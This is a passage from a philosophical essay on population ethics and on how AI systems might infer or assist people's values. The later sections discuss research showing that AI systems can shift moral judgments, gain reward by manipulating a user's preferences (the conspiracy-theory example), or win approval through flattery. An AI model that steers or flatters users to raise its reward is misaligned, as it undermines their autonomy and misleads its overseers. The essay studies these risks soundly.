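He considers several ways to pick a procedure, the most natural of which is to give the person all the facts. But if knowing some of the facts doesn't settle how Ruth should weigh total welfare against excellent lives, it is unclear why knowing all of them would. Even if she knew exactly what life in Z is like, she would still have to weigh it.

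Another way is to use whatever method of reflection Ruth endorses now. She may be undecided about that too, for instance about how much simplicity should count in ethics. This would also make the method immune to criticism, whereas people are willing to question their methods. If Ruth's method led her to conclude that she should stop caring about her children, she would begin to doubt it.

The remaining option is to use the method Ruth would endorse after ideal reflection, which is circular. Adding more reflection doesn't remove the circularity. If someone proposes that ten copies of her think for a thousand years, she can ask why not a hundred copies, or a million years, since more copies or more time might catch a mistake that the smaller panel missed.

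Carlsmith concludes that people have to create some of their values by choosing, and can't leave the whole task to a hypothetical self. He still thinks such selves make useful advisers. For example, none of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he did, even if those selves disagree about much else.

His argument is weaker against realists, who can call a procedure good if it tends to lead people to the truth about value. It also leaves open the possibility that every sensible procedure would lead Ruth to the same world. But it does show that anyone without an independent standard needs that convergence, and nobody has shown that it would happen for A and Z. A reader commented on his essay that people differ in how much they have to lose by deferring to a reflection procedure. Someone who is unsure gives up little,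 while someone with a firm conviction may be giving up something worth fighting for. Ruth is in a better position to defer after two weeks than she was on the first afternoon.

### Judgements that survive counter-arguments

Cailloux and Meinard (2018), in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, make a more modest proposal that an adviser could partly test. They drop the all-knowing self and ask only how a real person responds to arguments. Their definitions rely on her "perspective", which includes everything that affects her response at a given moment, such as the arguments she has in mind and her mood.

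- An argument supports a proposition if she thinks that she should accept the proposition if the argument holds.
- One argument trumps another, from a given perspective, if she thinks it makes the other ineffective.
- An argument is decisive if no argument trumps it from any perspective she could have.
- A proposition is justifiable if a decisive argument supports it.
- A proposition is untenable if, for every argument that supports it, there is a decisive argument that trumps that argument from every perspective.

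Her deliberated judgement is the set of all justifiable propositions on the topic. The standards for what makes an argument good are entirely her own, but the judgement also depends on which arguments the analyst includes. If the analyst includes only the arguments available now, the judgement can change when someone thinks of a new one. Including every possible argument would fix the judgement, but nobody can examine them all.

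When neither of two arguments ever trumps the other, incompatible propositions can both be justifiable. Cailloux and Meinard give the example of two equally credible weather forecasts, one predicting rain and the other predicting none. A person in this position isn't incoherent, and an adviser should tell her that the case is balanced.

Ruth could be in a worse position than having balanced arguments. On some days, she trusts Huemer's premises more than her feeling that A is better, and thinks they defeat it. On others, she thinks A is so plainly better that one of the premises must be false. Each argument trumps the other from some perspective, so neither is decisive. Unless there is a decisive argument she hasn't heard, neither "A is better" nor "Z is better" is justifiable for her. Neither is untenable either, because she has no decisive argument against it.

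Cailloux and Meinard prove that every proposition on the topic is either justifiable or untenable if four conditions hold:

- If she changes her mind about whether one argument trumps another, some further argument must trump the first of them. A change of mood alone isn't enough.
- If a decisive argument always trumps an objection, she must be willing to accept a version of the original argument that answers the objection in advance.
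- No argument faces infinitely many counter-arguments.
- No chain of arguments that trump one another goes on forever or runs in a circle.

Ruth violates the last condition because her two arguments form a circle. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so she may still have a deliberated judgement, but they don't guarantee that she does.

An analyst tests a proposed account of someone's deliberated judgement by questioning her. In the paper's example, a politician is deciding whether to promise more public money for biodiversity than for foreign relations. The analyst thinks she should, because a large survey suggests voters would support it. He asks whether she agrees that the survey supports the promise, then shows her the objection that the survey's measure is crude. If she finds the objection convincing, he must produce a reply that she thinks defeats it, perhaps that people's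 views about biodiversity are rough too, so a very precise measure would be misleading. For any proposition he says she should reject, he must be able to defeat every argument she thinks supports it. If the four conditions hold, any account that passes the whole test matches her deliberated judgement exactly.

The full test covers every argument, but an analyst knows only some of them. Cailloux and Meinard call their conditions "quite heroic" and prove a second theorem with weaker ones. It requires a smaller set of well-behaved arguments that can defeat or replace any argument outside the set. This might work for a budget decision after a thorough search of the literature. In population ethics, where philosophers still publish new arguments and replies, it would be rash to assume that anyone has such a set.

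Cailloux's later paper, *Falsifiability of theories of deliberated preferences* (2023), makes the order of arguments explicit. He calls an argument decisive if the person always chooses the same option whenever that argument is one of the last two she has heard. Two decisive arguments can't favour different options, because if she heard one straight after the other, she would have to choose both. If no argument is decisive for her, she has no deliberated preference.

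This definition is clean, but it makes deliberated preferences hard to observe. Once Ruth has heard about A+, nobody can find out how she would have reacted to doubts about large numbers if she had heard those first. An observer can follow each person along only one path through the arguments. Cailloux proves that whenever there are at least two arguments, no set of observations can verify a theory that would let us narrow down someone's deliberated preference from her reactions. Observations can still refute some theories. If a theory predicts that everyone will choose Z after hearing about A+, one person who then chooses A refutes it. But researchers would have to learn about Ruth mainly from other people and assume that she resembles them.

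### Extrapolated and assisted deliberation

Proposals for AI systems usually have the system predict or assist reflection that nobody could carry out unaided. The best-known is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2004. An AI system would estimate what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, and were closer to the people they wished to be. It would then act on the wishes that people would share under those conditions.

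Yudkowsky expected some extrapolations to fail. He called unpredictability in a person's extrapolated wishes "spread", and the difficulty of explaining those wishes to her present self "distance". If small differences in Ruth's reflection led to A in half the cases and Z in the other half, the spread would be large and the system should give her wishes about the two worlds little influence. This is a sensible response to path dependence, where the result of reflection depends on the order or manner in which a person encounters considerations. But it works only if the system has the option of doing little, and someone must also decide in advance how much agreement is enough.

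Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested in 2012 that a thought experiment could define an AI system's goal. A simulated person would think for as long as she liked, with enormous computing power, and then write down a utility function. The AI system would pursue its best estimate of that function without running the whole simulation. Its designers wouldn't have to describe good reflection in detail, since the simulated person could work that out for herself. But the proposal depends on her reflecting well. If Ruth were the simulated person, she could get stuck or write down whichever function she happened to favour when she stopped.

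Christiano's later work relies more on assistance. A person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, AI systems answer those, and she combines the answers. Developers then train a new system to imitate the result, and she repeats the process with this stronger system. Ruth might ask one copy of the system to find the weakest premise in Huemer's argument and another to describe an ordinary day at welfare 1. Christiano has argued that even if a program can't infer what people want in very remote situations, it may be able to infer enough to guide their deliberation. The program would learn how Ruth wants to think about Z before trying to learn what she thinks of Z. One researcher who had discussed the matter with Stuart Russell believed that Russell had a similar view about population ethics.

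Using preferences after ideal reflection as the target assumes that people have good preferences about how to deliberate. A commenter objected that deliberation may be safe only because people can't do everything they want to their own minds. For example, someone might want to make herself 100 percent certain that God exists before thinking any further. She can't do that now, so she keeps thinking and may realize that it was a bad idea. A system that granted her wish would end her reflection at the first step.

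Issa Rice's survey compares eight routes to people's actual preferences, including people thinking for a very long time, simulated brains doing the same, and AI systems debating each other in front of a human judge. Some routes would give Ruth an explicit answer that she could understand and question. Others might leave her values implicit in how the system behaves, so she might not notice that it had settled on Z. Rice asks whether better deliberation always leads to better outcomes or whether any method above some threshold is good enough. If there is a threshold, the differences between methods matter much less, but no one has shown where it lies. A commenter on the survey gives grounds for doubt, writing that individuals who deliberate alone often get stuck or go astray, that groups often do too, and that nobody understands well why civilisation as a whole sometimes makes progress.

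### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda gives idealised selves a much smaller role. It starts from partial preferences, such as wishing to be rich rather than poor, which compare two situations that differ in only one respect. Armstrong finds these in the models people use when they think, so he doesn't rely on behaviour alone, which he and Mindermann had shown to be insufficient. He acknowledges that treating these mental comparisons as preferences is an assumption that the facts don't require.

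The partial preferences come from the brief hypothetical questions described earlier. There are far too many questions to ask, so *One-step hypothetical preferences* has the AI system estimate how a person would answer across a short period, such as a week. The answers will often conflict. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* summarises how the system would then combine the preferences. The system would sort them by level, start with the highest meta-preferences, and use the result at each level to adjust how it combines the preferences at the level below.

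A simplified calculation shows how this could work for Ruth. Suppose A scores 1 and Z scores 0 on her preference for excellent lives, which has a weight of 0.6. On her preference for a larger total, which has a weight of 0.4, A scores 0.5 and Z scores 1. She also has a meta-preference that welfare should simply add up, which moves weight from the first preference to the second.

| Weight moved by the meta-preference | Weight on excellent lives | Weight on larger total | Score for A | Score for Z |
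|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The method always gives an answer, but here the answer depends on how strongly she holds one meta-preference. That strength is hard to measure and may change as she thinks.

Armstrong doesn't claim to find the single correct function. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, an earlier version of the idea, he asks only for an adequate one. An adequate function must not lead to outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values, and it must give any strong preference a strong influence unless her other preferences firmly oppose it. He argues that elegant theories tend to leave out much of what people care about.

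The agenda has further protections for cases like A and Z. It gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, where familiar concepts may break down. For some preferences, it replaces the weighted sum with something closer to a minimum, so that a large gain in one can't make up for losing nearly all of another. Armstrong notes that people who say they accept total utilitarianism still don't feel that a trillion times as many people is a trillion times as good. He thinks such feelings are consistent when the question is whether to create new people. A system built this way would probably avoid Z, but Huemer would say that it does so by building in the bias he wants people to correct.

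Not everyone's preferences fit the scheme. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* mentions people who want a simple population ethics and would much prefer pure total utilitarianism to a mixture that is 99.99 percent total utilitarian. Any compromise defeats the point of that preference. Other people would reject whatever function a machine presented as theirs, simply because they dislike being told what they want. Armstrong gave the approach at least a 10 percent chance of leading to safe AI.

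### When meta-preferences are poor

Wei Dai, who has written on philosophical problems in AI safety, objected that the synthesis accepts people's meta-preferences as they are. He would worry less if Armstrong applied it to William MacAskill, a philosopher who works out his values by doing philosophy. But many people have meta-preferences that seem terrible to Dai, such as, perhaps, a wish never to question what they were taught. If there is a moral truth, people whose meta-preferences lead them to different values can't all be right, and the synthesis could make those values permanent before anyone found the error. Dai's example was total hedonic utilitarianism, on which only the sum of pleasure minus pain matters. If it were true, and Armstrong's method let it guide only a small share of the universe's resources, the outcome would be terrible. He thought that avoiding this might require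 some "metaphilosophical paternalism", in which designers would not simply accept each person's way of doing philosophy.

Armstrong replied that he would give more weight to ordinary preferences where meta-preferences are poor. He was also working on how to handle people who are ignorant but confident. He finds moral realism poorly defined and unlikely to be right. If strong evidence for it appeared, he would add it to the synthesis or tell people about it and let their preferences respond. Armstrong was aiming for an adequate outcome and doesn't believe an optimal one exists, so he accepted that MacAskill might find the resulting function somewhat ad hoc.

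The reply partly answers the objection. Widely shared preferences against pain and loneliness would block many disasters that a foolish meta-preference might cause. But someone still has to decide which meta-preferences are poor. Huemer might pick Ruth's readiness to trust a gut feeling about trillions of people, while a defender of A might pick her wish for a theory that adds everything up. The designers would give less weight to a different part of her thinking depending on whose advice they took, and could end up with a different world.

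*Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* compares the difficulty with cryptography, where programmers can use standard code that experts have tested instead of writing their own. Philosophy has no tested standard like this. A critic can usually show only that a view has an implication most people dislike, and anyone willing to accept the implication can keep the view. Tom did this when he followed Huemer's argument to Z. Designers equally comfortable with their own theory of value could build it into a powerful system, and people who later came to a different view through reflection might be unable to change the system.

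## When the way a question is put decides the answer

Designers who don't want to build their own theory of value into an AI system could have it help each person think. It would take Ruth through the arguments about A and Z, then act on her decision. But in the case Stuart Armstrong described in 2016, the help itself would determine what the person decided.

### Armstrong's two presentations

The person in Armstrong's case is committed both to avoiding a huge population of barely happy people and to adding up individual welfare. An AI system can make her aware of the conflict gradually (Armstrong calls this "differential") or all at once ("integral").

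The system might take her through Parfit's series of worlds from A to Z, asking at each step whether the next world is at least as good as the last. She agrees every time, and so gives up her dislike of Z. If the system instead describes A and Z side by side and tells her that Z is better if welfare is simply added up, she recoils from Z and stops believing that welfare adds up that way.

The argument has four premises:

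- Before the conversation she holds both commitments, and everything she has said and done reflects both.
- She would end up preferring Z after the gradual presentation and A after the all-at-once presentation.
- Nothing she has said or done favours one presentation over the other.
- Both presentations are within the ordinary ways in which people reflect.

If the first three premises are true, the data available before the conversation don't determine which world she prefers. The system could predict both of her reactions perfectly and still be unable to infer her preference. Whoever chooses the presentation therefore determines the result and, if the fourth premise is also true, can do so without lying to her or tampering with her mind.

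Armstrong gives a similar case about life extension. A person never wants to die in the coming year, but she doesn't want to live past a hundred, and she would like these attitudes to be consistent. One kind of introspection would remove her wish to die by a hundred, and another would eventually remove her wish to survive the next year.

Armstrong stipulates how the person would react to each presentation. Ruth doesn't fit the pattern well, since her friend put A and Z side by side and she still moved to Z for an hour. In Schoenegger and Grodeck's experiment, task order affected support for utilitarianism, which is slight evidence for the premise.

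The premise about ordinary reflection is harder to assess. Philosophers use both presentations, and both have known weaknesses, so disqualifying a presentation for such weaknesses would rule out both. The gradual one relies on many steps that each look harmless, and the person may never compare the start with the end. The all-at-once one requires her to picture Z, which Huemer thinks nobody can do.

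Each presentation can be part of ordinary reflection, but stopping after one does seem out of the ordinary, since someone who thought about the puzzle for a few weeks would probably come across both. If a system predicts that the other presentation would reverse her answer and doesn't show it to her, it is doing something no good teacher would do. Showing her both weakens Armstrong's argument without defeating it, because the system still has to put one first, and the order of cases affects even philosophers' judgements.

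Another way to stop the system from steering her is to let it use only evidence it can't affect. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, a companion post, suggests inferring what someone's reward function was from, say, her behaviour over the past year, and treating something as a bias only if she would agree that it is one. In Armstrong's case, a year's record would contain both commitments, so the system still wouldn't have an answer. It would have to ask her which commitment she considers a bias, and the post acknowledges that the system's choice of questions could influence her reply.

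The post's examples show how this could happen. In a well-known joke, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie instead of blueberry, hears there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. Someone who hears this joke will probably agree that the options they don't take shouldn't affect their choice. But a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy reasonably breaks that rule. Someone who thinks about the cake first may never accept the rule.

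### Reward functions that the system can change

Analysing cases like this requires a model in which an AI system's actions can change what a person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) builds one by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. A Markov decision process has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and one reward function that scores every step. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

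Carroll and colleagues add a set of cognitive states for the person, which include her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates things. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same step can score well under one and badly under another. The system's actions can change her cognitive state as well as the world. If no policy is best under every reward function she could come to have, they call the situation "normatively ambiguous", and someone has to decide which function counts.

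In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate this at −100 now, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would rate each further showing at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, converting him raises the total within three steps.

The paper compares eight notions of what it would mean to align a system with someone like Bob.

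| Notion | Which evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The system can gain by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything that happened | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in early views or make her later self miserable |
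| Natural-shift reward | Those she would have had without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on them, and can still lead to unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must not alter how her preferences develop | The system can often do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's, for the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
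| Privileged reward | One function that designers consider correct | Designers have to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every one she could come to have | Often only inaction is allowed |

Carroll and colleagues found that every notion either permits influence that the person may not want or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. Their small invented examples prove that each notion can fail but don't show how often it would. In one, adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial reward function makes him a poet and keeps urging him on after he has come to hate it. They also suggest that the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles final reward. People judge a reply after reading it, so a chatbot can score well by winning them over with flattery.

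Final reward and ParetoUD give very different results for Ruth. Suppose she has one reward function now and would have another after the gradual presentation, and the world stays on its present course if the system does nothing.

| Outcome | Ruth's score now | Her score after the gradual presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Present course | 6 | 6 |
| World A | 10 | 4 |
| World Z | 3 | 12 |

Under final reward, the system can leave Ruth's views alone and bring about A for a score of 10, or take her through the gradual presentation and bring about Z for a score of 12, so it does best to persuade her. If all her later scores were 3 lower, Z would score 9, and the system would do best to leave her views alone and bring about A. Whether the system tries to persuade her therefore depends on the size of a shift that choices can't reveal.

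ParetoUD permits a policy only if every one of her reward functions rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the permitted policies, it picks one that no other can beat on one reward function without scoring lower on another. She would later rate A below the present course and already rates Z below it, so neither is permitted. The system does nothing unless it can find a compromise, such as a world of 15 billion people at welfare 80, which she might rate at 8 now and 7 later. ParetoUD avoids the measurement problem because it compares scores only within a single reward function.

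ParetoUD's weakness is that it counts every reward function the system could bring about, even by brainwashing. If the system could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, that possible version of Bob can veto a policy. A more persuasive system could create more versions of Ruth, each with a veto, so ParetoUD would allow it to do less.

The model also can't be used to distinguish a good argument from a trick. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence on Bob can look desirable if the story is changed and the numbers are kept the same. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable. If that is right, designers need some other way to decide which kinds of influence to allow.

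### How the wording of a question changes the answer

Even a system that offers no arguments has to choose how to word its questions. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) influenced how people express preferences so that their answers would better fit the formula a program uses to interpret them. Participants compared pairs of short routes for a delivery vehicle on a grid, where each move lost a point, a coin earned one and the destination earned 50. One formula assumes people prefer the route that collects more points, while another assumes they prefer the route with less "regret", meaning the one that departs less from the best possible decisions.

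In the first experiment, 39 people saw each route's points on the screen, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. In the second, the researchers trained ten people to judge by points and ten to judge by regret, and compared them with ten who had no such training. Both methods moved people's answers significantly towards the intended formula. When the researchers trained people on one game and tested them on another, training on points still moved answers towards its formula but training on regret did not, perhaps because calculating regret tired people.

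Another experiment, with nine people in each group, changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about outcomes shifted answers slightly but significantly towards the points formula, while asking about decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, one question shifted answers significantly towards a formula it wasn't meant to promote. The groups were small, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but the last result suggests that the effects of wording are hard to predict.

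Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their method changes how people use their reward function without changing the function itself. This is credible for the delivery game, because they taught everyone the same scoring rule and could check what a program learned against that rule. Programs usually learned better reward functions from the altered answers.

Ruth might answer Z when asked "Which world contains more good?" and A when asked "Which world would you be sorrier to lose?" We couldn't show that the wording had changed only how she expressed herself, because we have no correct set of scores to check her answers against.

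### Conversations that change moral judgements

Experiments with chatbots come closer to Armstrong's case. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them alone once more. Causing harm led to a better overall outcome in half of the dilemmas but not in the other half. By comparing the two halves, the researchers estimated separately how much each person relied on rules and on consequences.

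Each group moved towards its own chatbot's principles. Straight after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their reliance on rules and by 0.98 in their reliance on consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. In a second experiment, with 274 people, those who had talked to the rule-based chatbot relied more on rules, and the researchers linked this to lower support for proposed policies, such as those on vaccination and euthanasia. The consequence-based chatbot had no comparable effect on policy views.

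Lyu and colleagues take the lasting shifts as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. Some participants may instead have remembered their earlier answers to the same dilemmas, although the researchers chose a two-week gap partly to limit this. The chatbots also argued for different principles, whereas Armstrong's system describes a single conflict in two ways.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports moving the same people's judgements in both directions. The 53 participants rated on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then argued for leniency on acts a participant had rated above 5 and for strictness on acts rated below 5. Among the 47 people who returned about two weeks later, harsh ratings fell from 7.5 before the conversation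 to 7.0 after it and 6.8 at the follow-up. Mild ratings, from a subset of 26 people, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings barely moved for acts that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate again, and ratings in the neutral condition started near the middle. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, but the sample is small enough to justify some caution. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo study of chatbot conversations about kidney markets and free trade, measured attitudes for up to 18 weeks and found that most changes lasted at least one week.

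These results don't show that people changed their minds by weighing reasons. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) investigated this in experiments with 189, 490 and 663 people. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. In the largest experiment, a chatbot recommended the selfish option and gave sensible reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as that a laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated. The sensible reasons persuaded people no more than the recommendation alone, and the absurd ones pushed people away from the selfish option. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a trolley problem.

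Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a chatbot's moral advice as long as the advice seems good enough. Reasons may matter more in Ruth's case, since everyone already knows why $300 is better than $200, while few people have thought of the argument about A+. But a system that recommended one of the worlds might influence her as much as either of Armstrong's presentations, without her reflecting at all.

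### Telling help from manipulation

Researchers disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives counterexamples to the influential idea that manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reason. Charm and peer pressure can manipulate people without seeming to bypass their reason. People who take a credible person's word for something do little conscious reasoning, but they usually aren't being manipulated. Designers could instead use more specific tests, such as whether the system is truthful, whether it is balanced, and whether the person endorses its influence before or after the conversation.

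Truthfulness clearly helps. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When the standard version of GPT-4o argued for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100. When the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate information, belief rose by about 4.6 points, while arguments against the theory worked about as well as before. About 6 percent of the restricted chatbot's claims for the theories were still false, so the 4.6-point rise doesn't measure the effect of true statements alone.

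Armstrong's gradual presentation is a better counterexample because every sentence in it can be true even if the system chose it to get Ruth to Z. The evidence on true but misleading statements is mixed. In one analysis in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), such statements were associated with successful persuasion, but in another only flattery was. Persuaders also hardly ever used true but misleading statements without outright falsehoods. The best fix is to require the system to disclose anything it expects would change her mind, including the other presentation.

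*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) lists presenting multiple perspectives as one way to support people's capacity to form their own beliefs. But *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for chatbots, deducts points when a chatbot uses unsolicited counterarguments to steer a user away from a stated value. An argument for Z could therefore count in a chatbot's favour by the first standard and against it by the second.

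A balanced system can also manipulate. If it has worked out that Ruth will keep whichever view she reaches last, it could give her both presentations at equal length and still steer her by putting the gradual one second. To prevent this, it should choose the order without regard to the result, for instance by tossing a coin, and tell her if people's answers are known to depend on the order. The test should apply only where careful people disagree, because on questions with known answers, balance would make false claims seem more credible than they are.

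Another approach is to ask Ruth's permission first. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes manipulation as covertly pursuing an undisclosed objective to which the user has not consented. But Ruth could agree to a conversation about population ethics without knowing that the order of topics might decide her answer. She could also refuse to hear any argument for Z, and a system that respected her refusal would shield her from good arguments as well as bad ones. A better approach would be to ask her to approve a method instead of a conclusion, tell her how each method tends to affect people, and let her stop or change methods at any time.

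She might choose a Socratic dialogue, in which the system mainly asks questions. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) describes the Socratic tradition as the only general model so far for changing people's views while preserving their autonomy. The model is attractive, but the questioner still chooses what to ask next, and Armstrong's system could deliver either presentation entirely through questions.

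Endorsement afterwards is the least reliable test if the system asks for it straight away. Bob, for example, endorses his conversion once he is a conspiracy theorist. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations between real users and Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Each form of potential for severe distortion appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of user feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. Some people who had sent messages drafted by the chatbot later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

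An endorsement means more if the person still holds it later, after learning how they were led to it. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot argued some participants into a conspiracy theory. The researchers then told these participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. For Ruth, disclosure would mean telling her why the system chose the gradual presentation and then showing her the other one.

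If Ruth still prefers Z a month later, and most people who see the presentations in the opposite order also settle on Z, her endorsement is good evidence of what she prefers. But if people keep whichever view they reached last, either order could pass all four tests, even with the repairs, and the two orders would lead people to prefer different worlds. The system should then tell Ruth that her answer depends on the order, and not record her latest answer as her preference.

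## Choosing before the question is settled

Suppose an AI system has shown Ruth both presentations of the argument and told her that people's answers depend on the order, and she is still undecided. She may have to decide anyway, perhaps because she sits on a panel that must put a value on additional lives in a long-range forecast by Friday. She won't have settled the choice between A and Z by then, but she could say how likely she thinks each theory of population ethics is to be true. Philosophers have proposed several rules for turning those probabilities into a decision.

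The rules treat her doubt as doubt about which world is morally better, so they suit her best if she wants whichever world is in fact better.

### Averaging across theories

*Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) examines maximising expected moral value, the rule that most resembles the ordinary treatment of risk. For each option, Ruth multiplies the value each theory assigns to it by her credence in that theory, then adds up the results. She picks the option with the highest sum. The rule therefore accounts for both how likely each theory is and how much is at stake according to it. People lock their bicycles for a similar reason. Theft on any given day is unlikely, but losing a bicycle is much worse than having to turn a key. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives a book-length treatment of the approach, which it calls maximising expected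 choiceworthiness.

Suppose Ruth gives the total view a credence of 1 percent and the average view 99 percent. To combine the two views, she needs a common unit, so let one point of average welfare be worth 10 billion points of total welfare. This rate has some appeal because raising everyone in A by one point adds 10 billion to the total and 1 to the average, which makes the change equally important on both views.

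World A has a total of 1 trillion and an average of 100, so its expected value is

0.01 × 1 trillion + 0.99 × 100 × 10 billion = 1 trillion.

World Z has a total of 2 trillion and an average of 1, so its expected value is

0.01 × 2 trillion + 0.99 × 1 × 10 billion = 29.9 billion.

A wins easily. If we add people to Z while keeping every life there at welfare 1, the average view's contribution stays at 9.9 billion, because the average doesn't change, but every extra trillion people adds 10 billion through the total view. Z overtakes A once it holds about 99 trillion people. Beyond that size, Ruth must choose Z under the rule, even though she is 99 percent sure that it is far worse.

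Greaves and Ord show that something similar happens in several kinds of case. In the simplest, someone adds one person whose life is worth living but below the average. On the total view, the addition is worth that person's welfare, however many other people exist. On the average view and the variable-value theories, it does some harm, but the harm shrinks towards nothing as the existing population grows. So with any credence in the total view, the addition counts as better once the population is large enough. Defenders of variable-value theories designed them to do the reverse, agreeing with the total view about small populations and with the average view about large ones.

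Strictly, the theory that prevails in large populations is a critical-level theory, and the total view is the version with a critical level of zero. If Ruth has some credence in several of these theories, their combined effect is that of a single theory whose critical level is the average of theirs, weighted by her credence in each. Suppose she gives 1 percent to the total view and 0.25 percent to a theory with a critical level of 5. The combined level is then exactly 1, so extra lives add nothing to Z's value, and it never matches A's. With slightly more credence in the second theory, every extra life counts against Z. However, a large enough world of people at welfare 2 would still beat A, a result that opponents of the repugnant conclusion would also want to avoid.

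### What a point of average welfare is worth

Neither theory contains the rate of 10 billion, and the result depends heavily on it. With the same credences, changing the rate gives these figures:

| One point of average welfare is worth | Z overtakes A at |
|---|---|
| 100 million units of total welfare | just under 2 trillion people |
| 1 billion units | 10.8 trillion people |
| 10 billion units | 99 trillion people |
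| 1 trillion units | about 9,800 trillion people |

In the first row, the Z that Ruth's friend originally described has already won.

Greaves and Ord describe several ways to set such a rate. One is to find changes that should have the same value under both theories and match the scales there. The rate of 10 billion does this for a one-point gain for everyone in A. But a one-point gain for everyone in Z adds 2 trillion to the total, so matching the scales there gives a rate of 2 trillion. Z would then need about 19,600 trillion people to rank above A, nearly 200 times as many as before.

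Another method uses only the structure of each theory, for instance by rescaling the theories so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same size in each. If A and Z are the only options, the two theories then have equal stakes, and the one with 99 percent of Ruth's credence determines the choice however large Z becomes. But adding a third option can widen the gap in one theory before rescaling and so reverse the overall ranking of A and Z.

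Some philosophers deny that comparisons between theories mean anything, and if they are right, the rule can't be applied. Others would let each person choose her own rate, much as some statisticians let people choose their own starting probabilities. That would help Ruth little, because to choose a rate she would have to decide how much total welfare makes up for a loss of average welfare, which is very close to the question she has been unable to answer.

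The problem extends beyond worlds of trillions to choices about extinction risk. Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity can expect another million years, with 7 billion people in each century, and that people alive now could cut the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1 percent of their lifetime welfare. They compare the total view with a theory on which only existing people count, and assume that helping those people has the same value on both. The sacrifice's net gain on the total view is then 99 times its net loss on the other theory. Someone should therefore make the sacrifice if her credence in the total view is more than about a hundredth of her credence in its rival. In a rough calculation about settling 100,000 planets, the ratio of gain to loss is 100 million to one.

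Critics call this sort of result fanatical, because a theory that someone thinks is almost certainly false can determine what she does. Greaves and Ord take the complaint seriously and compare it with a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger offers you any reward you name in return for your wallet, and however little you trust him, handing it over has the higher expected value if the promised reward is large enough. Almost everyone thinks handing it over would be a mistake. But people are right to insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, so Greaves and Ord think the puzzle justifies revising expected-value reasoning only for absurdly small probabilities of absurdly large gains.

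They treat extinction risk like insurance, since they think an honest inquirer should give the total view a credence of at least about 1 percent. They are less comfortable with the rule's verdict on A and Z, which holds at any credence above zero and looks more like the mugging. The distinction is sensible, but Ruth's case is hard to classify. Her credence of 1 percent is not absurdly small, yet Z can always be made large enough for that 1 percent to decide the choice. The analysis also excludes theories on which some worlds can't be ranked, so it doesn't apply to someone who takes those theories seriously.

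### Following one theory, or letting them vote

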